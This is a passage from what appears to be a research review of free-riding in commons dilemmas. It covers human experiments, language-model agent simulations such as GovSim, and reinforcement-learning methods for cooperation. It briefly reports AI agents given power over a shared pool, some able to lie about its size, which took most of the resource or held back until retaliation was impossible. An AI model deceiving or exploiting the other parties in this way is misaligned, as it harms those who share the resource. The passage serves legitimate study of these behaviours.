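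These students did respond across games. In the more valuable game, they cooperated about 91% of the time after their partner had cooperated in both games, but only 65% if the partner had defected in the other one. Their lower cooperation began in the first round, before they had anything to respond to, so retaliation can't fully explain it. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may approach two simultaneous games differently from one. AI agents might not share this tendency. Neither study included a shared pool, so neither shows whether a private relationship can protect one.

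### Refusing help to free-riders

*Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'* (Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, 2002) combined a public goods game with a game in which players could help each other individually. In Hamburg, 114 students played in groups of six under pseudonyms. In public goods rounds, each could contribute 2.50 German marks to a shared pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In helping rounds, each could pay 2.50 marks to give another player 4 marks. The recipient could never repay the same donor, but everyone could see what the recipient had done so far in both games.

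This is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Contributions to the pool stayed high in ten groups that alternated between the two games, but fell in nine groups that began with eight public goods rounds in a row. In the alternating groups, players who had just refused to contribute were significantly less likely to receive help in the next round.

A free-rider kept 2.50 marks a round but gave up the 0.83 that would have come back from the pool, for a net gain of 1.67. Each time someone refused to help, the free-rider lost 4 marks, so free-riding didn't pay if it raised the chance of a refusal by more than 42 percentage points. The person who refused kept 2.50 marks, and the other four players lost nothing from the refusal.

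All groups ended with four public goods rounds. About half learned beforehand that no more helping rounds would follow, and their contributions fell, while contributions held up in the groups that could still expect helping rounds. Much of the cooperation therefore seems to have come from concern about losing help later.

Reputation may also reduce the need for fines. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes an experiment in which people could both build reputations and punish free-riders. They rarely used punishment, and mostly against the worst offenders.

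#### Why refusing avoids second-order free-riding

Contributors save money by leaving others to fine free riders, but lose money by leaving others to refuse free riders help, because they keep paying to help them. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) built a model around this difference in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*. Members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a public good at a net cost of C. In each later period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and every other member can provide help worth b at a cost of a. "Shunners" contribute, and help only members in good standing. A player who didn't contribute stays in bad standing permanently, while a contributor who failed to help someone in good standing can recover by helping later.

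If w is the chance of another period and e the chance that a player accidentally fails to help, a population of shunners resists defectors when

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − a)(1 − we) > C.

The left side is the value of belonging to the mutual aid system. In one of the paper's examples, each of 100 members can give help worth 2 units by giving up 1, the game lasts 20 periods on average, and 5% of attempts to help fail. Mutual aid is then worth about 17.9 units to each member, well above the 5 units a member gives up by contributing. A game that lasted six periods on average would be long enough. Group size hardly matters, because members of a larger group need help less often but receive it from more people.

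Mistakes give shunners an advantage over players who help everyone, because whenever a member falls into bad standing by accident, shunners withhold help and keep the payoff that the others give up by helping. Under individual fines, mistakes favour second-order free-riders instead.

In this model, shunners can't spread from a small minority in a population that already practises mutual aid but ignores contributions to the pool. The others consider non-contributors to be in good standing, so when a shunner refuses to help one, they stop helping the shunner. Players make the same mistake when they take someone who withdraws from the pool for a free-rider. Shunners lose more help when mutual aid lasts longer, which makes the obstacle larger.

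The condition also doesn't include the benefit of the public good, so mutual aid can enforce contributions that harm the group, as fines did in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone knows and agrees on each player's history. Somebody has to keep that record, and if doing so takes effort, players can free-ride on the record-keeping instead.

### Rewarding contributors privately

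Private rewards can work without a record of how everyone has treated everyone else. Rand and colleagues put 192 people in groups of four that stayed together for 50 rounds. Each player had 20 units a round, and contributions to the shared pool were multiplied by 1.6. After seeing the contributions, players in some groups could pay 4 units to give any other player 12. In other groups they could pay 4 to make another player lose 12, and in a third set they could do either. Players kept the same ID number throughout and saw who had rewarded or fined them, but not what the others did to one another.

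A player who kept all 20 units gained 12, the same amount they lost when one co-player withheld a reward. If all three co-players withheld their rewards, the free-rider lost 36 units and each co-player saved 4.

Full contribution was reached by 8 of the 11 groups with rewards and 8 of the 10 with fines, but only 4 of the 16 with neither option. Among groups that could use both, those more inclined to reward good contributors contributed more, whereas fining low contributors made no significant difference.

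Even the lowest-earning group with rewards alone earned more than the highest-earning group with fines alone. However, much of that advantage arose because each reward tripled the money spent on it. Each player could earn 56 units a round if everyone contributed and rewarded everyone else, but at most 32 in groups with fines. As a share of the maximum possible, earnings didn't differ significantly between groups with rewards and groups with fines. The advantage of rewards therefore depends on players being able to offer something worth more to the recipient than what the giver gives up.

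In the sanctions experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted for language models, rewards were a weaker tool because they created no extra value and the agents couldn't recognise each other from one round to the next.

In one of Rand and colleagues' groups, contributions to the pool collapsed while three of the six pairs of players kept rewarding each other, so these players had kept their private exchanges separate from the pool. The experiment had no groups that exchanged rewards without a shared pool, so it can't show whether disputes over the pool damaged private cooperation. The results of Rossetti and colleagues suggest that combining games might damage it.

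### Expelling free-riders

If members divide a good among themselves, expelling a free-rider leaves more for everyone else. In the five-player game, four contributors get 16 units each when they share the pool with a free-rider and 20 when they expel it. The expelled player ends with its own 10. A contract that compensates contributors in full gives the same payoffs, but with expulsion nobody has to collect or transfer money.

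*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested expulsion with 128 students in groups of 16. Each student had 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 rounds, and every dollar contributed returned 20 cents to each member. After every round except the last, members could vote to expel others. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group with half the income and no votes. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents.

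In groups without votes to expel members, contributions fell from 67% of income in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with votes, they started at 83% and reached 98% by round 12. Average earnings rose, even counting the people who were expelled. These groups expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Other students played two games with votes, and expelled an average of 2.25 members in the first and 1.25 in the second. People who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, usually took them as a warning and contributed more.

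The votes were well targeted, as groups expelled only their lowest contributors. But most of those expelled had contributed something, just over 6 dollars on average in their last round. In this game a member's return didn't depend on how many people shared the pool, so losing such a contribution cost each remaining member about 1.20 dollars a round. Expulsion therefore avoids a loss to the remaining members only when the expelled person contributes nothing or uses up something the others need.

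Contributions also dropped sharply in the final round, when nobody could vote any more. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust each other. They also point out that expulsion can't protect goods such as clean air, because a group can't stop free-riders from using them.

### What AI agents would need

All three responses need players who keep the same identity from one round to the next. Their other requirements differ:

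| Response | Who needs a record of contributions | Who must meet the free-rider again | What the free-rider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help | Anyone who might be asked for help | Any of these potential helpers | Help |
| Withholding rewards | The free-rider's partners | The same partners | Their rewards |
| Expulsion | Voters, or whoever controls access | The group or service | Access to the shared good |

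The anonymous assistants in the running example have no record of each other's conduct and no private dealings in which they could withhold help. A developer could create such dealings, for instance by letting assistants pass on results they have already fetched, which would save the recipient a request. The service's operator is better placed than the assistants to penalize overuse, because it could require accounts, record each account's use and block the heaviest users.

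#### Language models that choose their partners

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests reputation and partner choice in a simulated market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 made pairwise trades of three goods over 200 rounds. Each could produce one good but needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

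The table shows the average gain of an honest agent, added up over the rounds:

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Scores, plus a choice of partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Fines | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Of these four conditions, agents did best when they could cut ties with cheats and seek new partners. The scores alone didn't help, which fits the poor results for reputation in CoopEval. But Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and the agents already differed before any cheats arrived, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. Agents in every condition also remembered their own past trades and could refuse to deal with a cheat, so even those with only messages could practise targeted reciprocity.

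This market has no shared pool, so it doesn't test whether partner choice protects one. Ng and Shen cite a closer test, a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues of RepuNet, a system that combines reputations with the ability to cut ties. With RepuNet, cooperation among language-model agents in public goods games rose from 19% to 85%.

#### New names and extra copies

The scoring rule in Ng and Shen's market may help explain why scores had so little effect. Every trader started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade replaced only a tenth of the old score. A new cheat therefore looked as trustworthy as the best honest trader, and still had a score of 0.59 after cheating five times in a row. If traders had been able to change their names, cheats could have reset their scores to 1 at any time.

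Renaming limits every response in the table, because a free-rider never has to lose more than it would by taking a new identity. In the earlier group of 100 with three helping partners, a player that free-rides and refuses to help saves 15.8 units in a round. If a new name is free and newcomers receive help at once, the player can do this in every round. If newcomers must wait one round for help, the player loses 18 units each time it renames, which is more than it saves. But every honest newcomer also loses 18 units, so part of the collateral harm returns.

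A different problem arises when one developer supplies many copies of an assistant, say 90 of the 100 on the service. If each copy has its own record, the developer can replace a copy that has a bad record with a fresh one. If all 90 share a record, one user who instructs an assistant to flood the service damages the standing of the other 89. Copies also undermine voting. Under the rule Cinyabuguma and colleagues used, someone who controlled eight of the 16 members could expel anyone else.

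Records tied to the person or company responsible for an agent would make renaming and copying less useful, but would reduce anonymity. A service could also require a refundable deposit, which costs an honest newcomer less than a permanent fee.

The code-hosting sites that AI crawlers overloaded face the same choice between a response that affects everyone and one that depends on identifying who caused the problem. Slowing down all traffic also slows ordinary visitors. Blocking only the crawlers that caused the overload would spare those visitors, but a crawler that returns under a different name and address can go unrecognised and get through again.

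## Commons simulated with language-model agents

Researchers can't easily experiment on real commons, so they study how language-model agents share simulated resources. Much of this work builds on the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024).

In GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all five catches happen at once. The agents then learn who caught what and discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same mathematics.

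### How much each agent can catch

If the lake holds S tons and the group catches H, the next month starts with 2(S − H) tons, capped at 100. The stock doesn't shrink as long as the group catches no more than half of it. When the lake is full, the group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, which gives each of the five agents 10 tons a month and 120 tons over the year.

This lake, unlike the fishery in the earlier examples, doesn't recover just because everyone returns to a sustainable share. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month while the other four catch 10 each. The remaining 40 tons double to 80. If all five then catch 8 tons a month, the lake stays at 80 and the group loses 100 tons over the year. If they all cut back to 6 tons for one month, the lake refills and the group loses only 10 tons. The over-harvester still gains 6 tons overall, and each of the others loses 4.

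The group therefore does best if everyone catches less for a while. Retaliating by catching more depletes the stock further, as in the earlier fishery. If one agent never stops overfishing, however, the others have to keep holding back. Suppose it catches 20 tons every month. If the others continue to catch 10 tons each, the lake runs out in the third month. They can keep it full by catching 7.5 tons each, a quarter less.

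GovSim has no fines and no way to exclude anyone. An agent can respond to an over-harvester by changing its own catch or by arguing, but only arguing can be directed at one agent. Agents know whom to argue with because everyone sees the individual catches, whereas players in the commons game of Willis and colleagues see only how many others cooperated.

### The original results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios, with all five agents in a group using the same model. These were the results in 2024:

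| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most groups of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month. The agents hadn't yet spoken to one another and had no past conduct to reciprocate, so no strategy that responds to earlier rounds could have prevented this.

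### Free-riding, miscalculation and miscoordination

A group can ruin a commons even if none of its members wants to exploit the others. Agents may miscalculate how much the group can take, or they may know the limit but fail to divide it between them. Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 tons of fish, and each knows that the group can safely catch 50. An agent that expects the other four to catch 8 tons each concludes that it can safely catch 18. If all five reason this way, they catch 90 tons and leave 10.

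Reciprocity addresses only free-riding. A threat to withdraw cooperation gives a free-rider a reason to stop, but it doesn't help an agent that has miscalculated to find the right catch, or help a group agree on how to divide it.

Many of the early GovSim failures look like miscalculation. Piatti and colleagues tested the models separately on skills the game requires, with 150 problems for each skill. When a model had to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Average scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long each model's groups survived. But stronger models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that miscalculation caused the collapses.

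Better evidence comes from prompting agents with universalization, the philosophers' term for asking "What if everybody did that?" Piatti and colleagues added a line to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. The line stated the limit, so agents no longer had to calculate it.

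Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and tested additional models, including GPT-4o-mini. The models tested in both studies passed or failed as before. Without the added line, the five GPT-4o-mini agents each caught exactly 20 tons in the first month of every run, which left no fish to replenish the lake. With the line, they each caught 10 tons in every month of the year.

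A committed free-rider could have read the same line and kept catching 20 tons, so the GPT-4o-mini agents had probably failed to work out the limit, although they may also have taken the line as a hint about how to behave. Agents can catch too little as well. In Curvo and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o's groups survived all 12 months but caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons per agent. The added line raised this to 116.

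Miscoordination is harder to isolate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied copies of one model that act at the same time without communicating. If each copy predicts what the others will do, they all make the same prediction and respond the same way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Yuan and colleagues told the agents to work out a division of labour from the task and a role label that everyone could see, rather than predict each other. In GovSim, this raised the total catch from 207 to 400.

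The new instructions changed neither the payoffs nor what the agents could observe, so incentives probably weren't why the original agents failed. But the instructions also told agents to divide a scarce resource into separate shares, which may have corrected a miscalculation as well. Letting a group talk before anyone harvests is another way to help it coordinate, and *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) does this in its version of the fishery.

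### A shared reserve with no communication

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) has the set-up closest to the running example, with four agents sharing an energy reserve. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity supply running. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see how much the others drew. They knew only their own situation, the level and condition of the reserve, and how much energy it would probably regain. An agent could respond to a falling reserve by drawing less, contributing some of its own surplus or drawing more, but none of these responses could target the agent responsible.

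The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full. Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it. The researchers varied only how quickly it regrew and measured how far it fell, on average, below the half-full level at which it regrows fastest. In this table, 0 means it never closed a round below that level and 1 would mean it was always empty:

| Most the reserve could regain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
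|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

In the last row, the agents needed 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round more than the reserve could regain. Leaving aside wear on the reserve, cutting each agent's night-time demand by about 5% would have closed that gap. But the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, and they bore most of the shortages themselves, in the second half of the run.

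Self-interest alone doesn't explain why the models depleted the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do under the same rules. Users who valued each round at 95% of the one before would preserve the reserve, while those who valued it at 90% would deplete it about as much as the models did. The groups therefore behaved like impatient users, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the cause was limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regrew, or a failure to coordinate.

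More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10, so its agents may have been planning badly. The extra reasoning made no clear difference for the other two models.

The study measured shortages and lost capacity for the whole group. All four agents were copies with the same instructions, so the study included no lone over-harvester. It also didn't measure how much one agent's excess harvest harmed the others.

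### Talking to an over-harvester

Discussion helped the agents in GovSim limit over-use. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs, over-use rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents settled on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. Excuses and punishments together made up about 1% of their messages, so the agents seem to have relied far more on negotiation and information than on threats.

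To test a deliberate free-rider, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then added a fifth. They told the newcomer to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and it hadn't seen the earlier discussions. Five of the 15 runs lasted the year, compared with eight without a newcomer, and the average catch fell from 66 units to 35. That average covers all five agents, so it doesn't show how much the original four lost. In one run they describe, the newcomer caught a lot at first and then cut back after the others explained their limit.

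Curvo and colleagues mixed models instead of giving one agent selfish instructions. GPT-4o-mini over-harvested in the first month, and DeepSeek-V3, which managed the lake almost perfectly on its own, tried to persuade it to stop:

| Group | Average months survived | Average catch per agent, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 96 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43 |
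| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 24 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 |

One or two GPT-4o-mini agents facing a DeepSeek majority reduced their catch after the first discussion. The DeepSeek agents didn't retaliate, and when the lake was in danger, they caught less than their share to save it. With one over-harvester, this unconditional response kept the lake from collapsing in all three runs. The group still lost about 23 tons per agent over the year, compared with the 2 tons per agent it would have lost with a quick recovery. Curvo and colleagues don't report how much of this loss fell on the four DeepSeek agents.

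One agent can persuade another to accept a catch limit that is still too high. In one published conversation, a DeepSeek agent proposes a limit of 10 tons each, and a GPT-4o-mini agent that has just caught 20 tons agrees. Ten tons each is sustainable only when the lake is full. If the other four agents had caught 10 tons each in the first month, the lake would have started the second month at 80 tons. With everyone catching the agreed 10 tons, it would have started the third month at 60 tons and the fourth at 20, and the next catch would have emptied it.

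Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted 3.7 months on average, roughly what this arithmetic predicts. Curvo and colleagues also attribute some of the later collapses to the excess catch in the first month. Two over-harvesters were harder to contain than one, as in Seyedin and colleagues' public goods games. In the lake, however, the second over-harvester may cause damage before the other agents can respond.

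### When one agent has more power

Some agents over-harvest deliberately. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a human experiment in which one group member has more power than the others. Four agents share a pool of 120 units, and whatever they leave each round doubles, up to 120. Ordinary agents can each take up to 30 units per round, and the sustainable amount is 15 each. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking 3 more units therefore raises an agent's earnings that round by 0.25 points and reduces those of each other agent by 0.75 points.

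A "boss" moves after the others and sees what they took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and can lie about it. Each percentage in this table comes from five runs, in which all four agents used the same model:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
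| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Miscalculation doesn't explain these collapses well. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount on all 50 questions of a separate test, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left in the pool and ended the game in the first round. Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the more the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed.

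Such a king free-rides in the sense of taking more than a sustainable share, but it doesn't profit. All four GPT-4o-mini agents together earned 42 points under a king, whereas each earned about 258 points on average when they were equals. A player that ignores a loss this large is unlikely to respond to a threat of retaliation. The kings in two surviving runs that Borah plots, one with GPT-4o and one with o3, behaved more strategically. They took little until the last round, when nobody could retaliate, and then took a large share.

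The other three agents couldn't talk to the king or punish it. They could only take more or less in the next round, and taking more would also have hurt the other subordinates. Borah measured payoff inequality and over-use by kings and subordinates separately. The study didn't test whether subordinates could discipline a king by taking more, or measure how much they would have lost by doing so.

### Punishments, norms and laws

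Other simulations let agents act against a single over-harvester without affecting the resource. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish a peer of their choice after seeing what some of the others did. Each round, they also propose rules in ordinary language and vote for one. They don't know the formula for their payoffs, so they must learn from experience how much they can harvest. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the resource collapses or any agent starves.

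Gupta and colleagues first tested simple programmed agents. When they disabled punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster. They then ran seven language models ten times in each condition. Where the resource regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted nearly all 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups lasted about 30. Some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms harvested too little and starved. An agent that always shows restraint therefore also needs to know how much restraint is needed to sustain the resource.

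The shared rule seems to have mattered more than copying successful peers. In further tests on three models, groups that only voted on a rule lasted 27 rounds on average, groups that only saw how well their peers were doing lasted 18, and groups with neither lasted 16. Groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, judging by the published averages. An over-harvester looks successful until the stock runs out, so learning from successful peers can spread over-harvesting.

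These tests didn't remove punishment, so they don't show how much it helped the language models. The main results also give survival times and efficiency for whole groups, which can't show whether agents punished over-harvesters or how much punishment harmed everyone else.

Agents can also change the rules for the whole group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim lake write laws as short computer programs. Voters see each law's immediate effects in a sandbox test, and the law passes if a majority approves. Laws can cap catches, penalize agents that exceed a cap, move fish between accounts or expel a named agent. Each agent needs 7 units a round and leaves the game if it can't cover this from its catch and savings.

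Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs in each condition. In a lake that could easily feed everyone, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% when agents could make laws, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Overshoot hardly changed, at 20.8% without laws and 19.8% with them. The laws may have helped more by moving fish to agents that were running short than by restraining over-harvesters.

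When the lake shrank until it couldn't feed all five agents, laws made almost no difference, and only one of the 40 groups with laws survived without starvation. At its smallest, the lake could sustain a catch of 28 units when full, enough for four agents, so expelling one agent early would have been enough. But of the 118 proposals in this condition that named someone to expel, 91 named at least two agents, and only one of those 91 passed. Across all lakes, agents approved 35% of proposed catch caps and 1.6% of proposed expulsions that named an agent.

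Most of these expulsions weren't reciprocity, because they were meant to reduce the number of agents the lake had to feed, whether or not the expelled agents had over-harvested. This difference did seem to affect how agents voted. In a separate test, Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposal provided. Support for expelling a peer fell by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the expelled agent would die reduced support by only 10 points.

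The simulations differ in whether an agent can respond to one over-harvester without affecting the others:

| Study | Possible responses | Could a response target one agent? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues; Curvo and colleagues | Change own catch, argue | Only by arguing | Catches and inequality for the whole group |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Change own use or contribution | No | Shortages for the whole group |
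| Borah | Change own catch | No | Over-use by role, inequality of payoffs |
| Gupta and colleagues | Change own catch, punish, vote on a rule | Yes, by punishing | Survival and efficiency of the whole group |
| Rehm | Change own catch, argue, vote on laws | Yes, through penalties or expulsion | Starvation, inequality and over-use for the whole group |

None of these measurements isolates collateral harm, so current estimates of it for language-model agents are based on arithmetic. To measure it, researchers would have to put a persistent over-harvester in otherwise identical groups and vary only how the other agents respond.

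### Objections to the simulations

Small changes in wording can greatly alter the results. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where agents remove trash, keeping the underlying mathematics the same. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in one month, kept the house liveable for all 12 months, and agents discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. In Rehm's experiment, agents sharing a shrinking lake approved their own expulsion 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

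In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded one another. Groups of three managed the resource clearly better with positive relations than with negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral had a different effect from not mentioning relations.

Comparisons may still be informative if the wording stays the same. The energy study changed only how fast the reserve regrew, and all three models began to deplete it at the same point. Sensitivity to wording also varies. Shen and colleagues' groups of five GPT-4.1 agents performed about the same whether their relations were described as positive or not described at all. But GPT-4o-mini collapsed in every ordinary GovSim run and survived every run with equal agents in Borah's similar game, so neither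 survival rate predicts how it would treat a real service.

These studies also often use few runs. A drop from eight to five surviving runs out of 15, as in the newcomer experiment, could easily be chance. Curvo and colleagues repeated most set-ups only three times. However, a second replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original findings on model size. The energy study used 180 runs, and in every model, every run just past the point where demand exceeded regrowth ended worse than any run at that point.

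Nearly all of these groups consisted of identical copies of one model, and only Curvo and colleagues mixed models. Copies tend to make the same mistake at once, such as catching 20 tons each, and a group of them is unlikely to contain a lone free-rider. Such groups are still realistic, since one developer may supply most of the assistants that use a service, but assistants on a real service would also have different users and instructions.

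A more basic objection is that agents may be acting out a familiar story about a commons instead of responding to incentives. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) found signs of this in its pilot. The prompt described a shared stock, but the software gave every agent whatever it requested, and no agent's use affected the others. The agents still behaved as the description implied. Gupta and colleagues partly avoid the problem by hiding the payoff formula, which leaves agents less to reproduce from memory. But their agents still rely on what they learned in training and what they can read during a run, whereas reinforcement-learning agents play the commons game Harvest many times and adjust to its actual rewards.

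## Building conditional or unconditional cooperation into AI agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it play a game many times and making the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a social dilemma, this usually produces agents that defect, because the reward for defecting is immediate and the damage to the group comes later. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing what each agent is rewarded for, or by making agents account for how others learn.

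### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents on two games that resemble simple video games. In Cleanup, a public goods game, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if agents clean up polluted water, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, a commons dilemma, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

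Ordinary learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for inequality from each agent's reward, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain human behaviour. If x_i is a player's own payoff and n is the group size, the player tries to maximize

x_i − α/(n − 1)·Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β/(n − 1)·Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0).

The first sum covers players who earned more, so α measures something like envy. The second covers players who earned less, so β measures something like guilt.

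In the five-player game with 10 units each and a multiplier of 2, a free-rider gains 6 units and ends 10 ahead of every contributor. Under the formula, if all four others contribute, guilt offsets the gain when β is at least 0.6. If only three of them contribute, β has to be at least 0.8, and with two it has to be at least 1.2, even if the player has no envy. An agent with this guilt term is therefore a conditional cooperator, because the penalty for free-riding shrinks as more of the others free-ride.

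In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to cooperate during training, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. But the method only worked when most or all of the group were guilty agents, which Hughes and colleagues call "quite exploitable".

Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent among five could sustain the apple supply by fining agents that over-harvested. The fines destroyed a large part of what the group collected. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, probably because a fine can discourage an agent from taking apples without teaching it to clean.

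### Imitating cooperation

A year later, *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used the same two games to train reciprocity directly. Each group had one "innovator", which learned only from its own apples, and four "imitators". An imitator also lost reward according to the squared difference between its own niceness and the innovator's.

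In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned. In the other, a neural network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered an imitator's future reward. Both versions gave less weight to older actions, so imitators gradually forgave.

Both versions earned the group more than selfish learning did. In Cleanup, the innovator learned to clean from time to time, and the imitators followed. In Harvest, selfish agents collected their apples, on average, only a tenth of the way through a game, compared with halfway if they had harvested evenly. Groups with imitators spread their harvest out more.

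The innovator learned to cooperate because all four imitators copied its greed, which left it worse off. Their copying also stripped the orchard for the imitators, so the punishment wasn't targeted. It worked because four of the five agents reacted to the same player in the same way, which made them an alliance large enough to control the group. With several innovators, each imitator would have had to decide whom to copy.

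When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together without any imitators and let them keep learning, contributions fell quickly.

### Shaping what others learn

An ordinary learning agent treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to influence what the others learn. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended this method from two players to groups of three to five.

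The SHAPER method plays 1,000 games of 100 rounds against ordinary learners, which adjust after every game. SHAPER changes its own strategy only after the whole series, based on its total reward. It can therefore benefit from giving up reward early if this teaches the others to behave differently later.

With three players, SHAPER did at least as well as its co-players and often exploited them. Its advantage shrank as groups grew, and it struggled most in games that reward cooperation only if a majority cooperates. The difficulty also depended on how easily players could reach that majority by chance. One of these games needed at least three cooperators in both its four-player and five-player versions, so players choosing at random would reach the threshold 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

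Using more shapers didn't solve the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups did best when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that total welfare fell.

### Since 2023

A newer shaping method, Advantage Alignment, gets closer to ordinary reciprocity. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, measure the advantage of an action to a player, meaning how much better it turns out for that player than expected. To the usual training signal they add

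(the agent's own past advantages) × (the other player's current advantage).

Training makes the agent more likely to help the other player if the interaction has gone well for the agent, and more likely to do harm if it has gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. That result may be fragile, since *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) failed to reproduce it in any of six training runs.

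Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a seven-player version of Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit scores 1, each copy scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. This is the best evidence so far that learning agents can sustain a commons alongside persistent over-harvesters.

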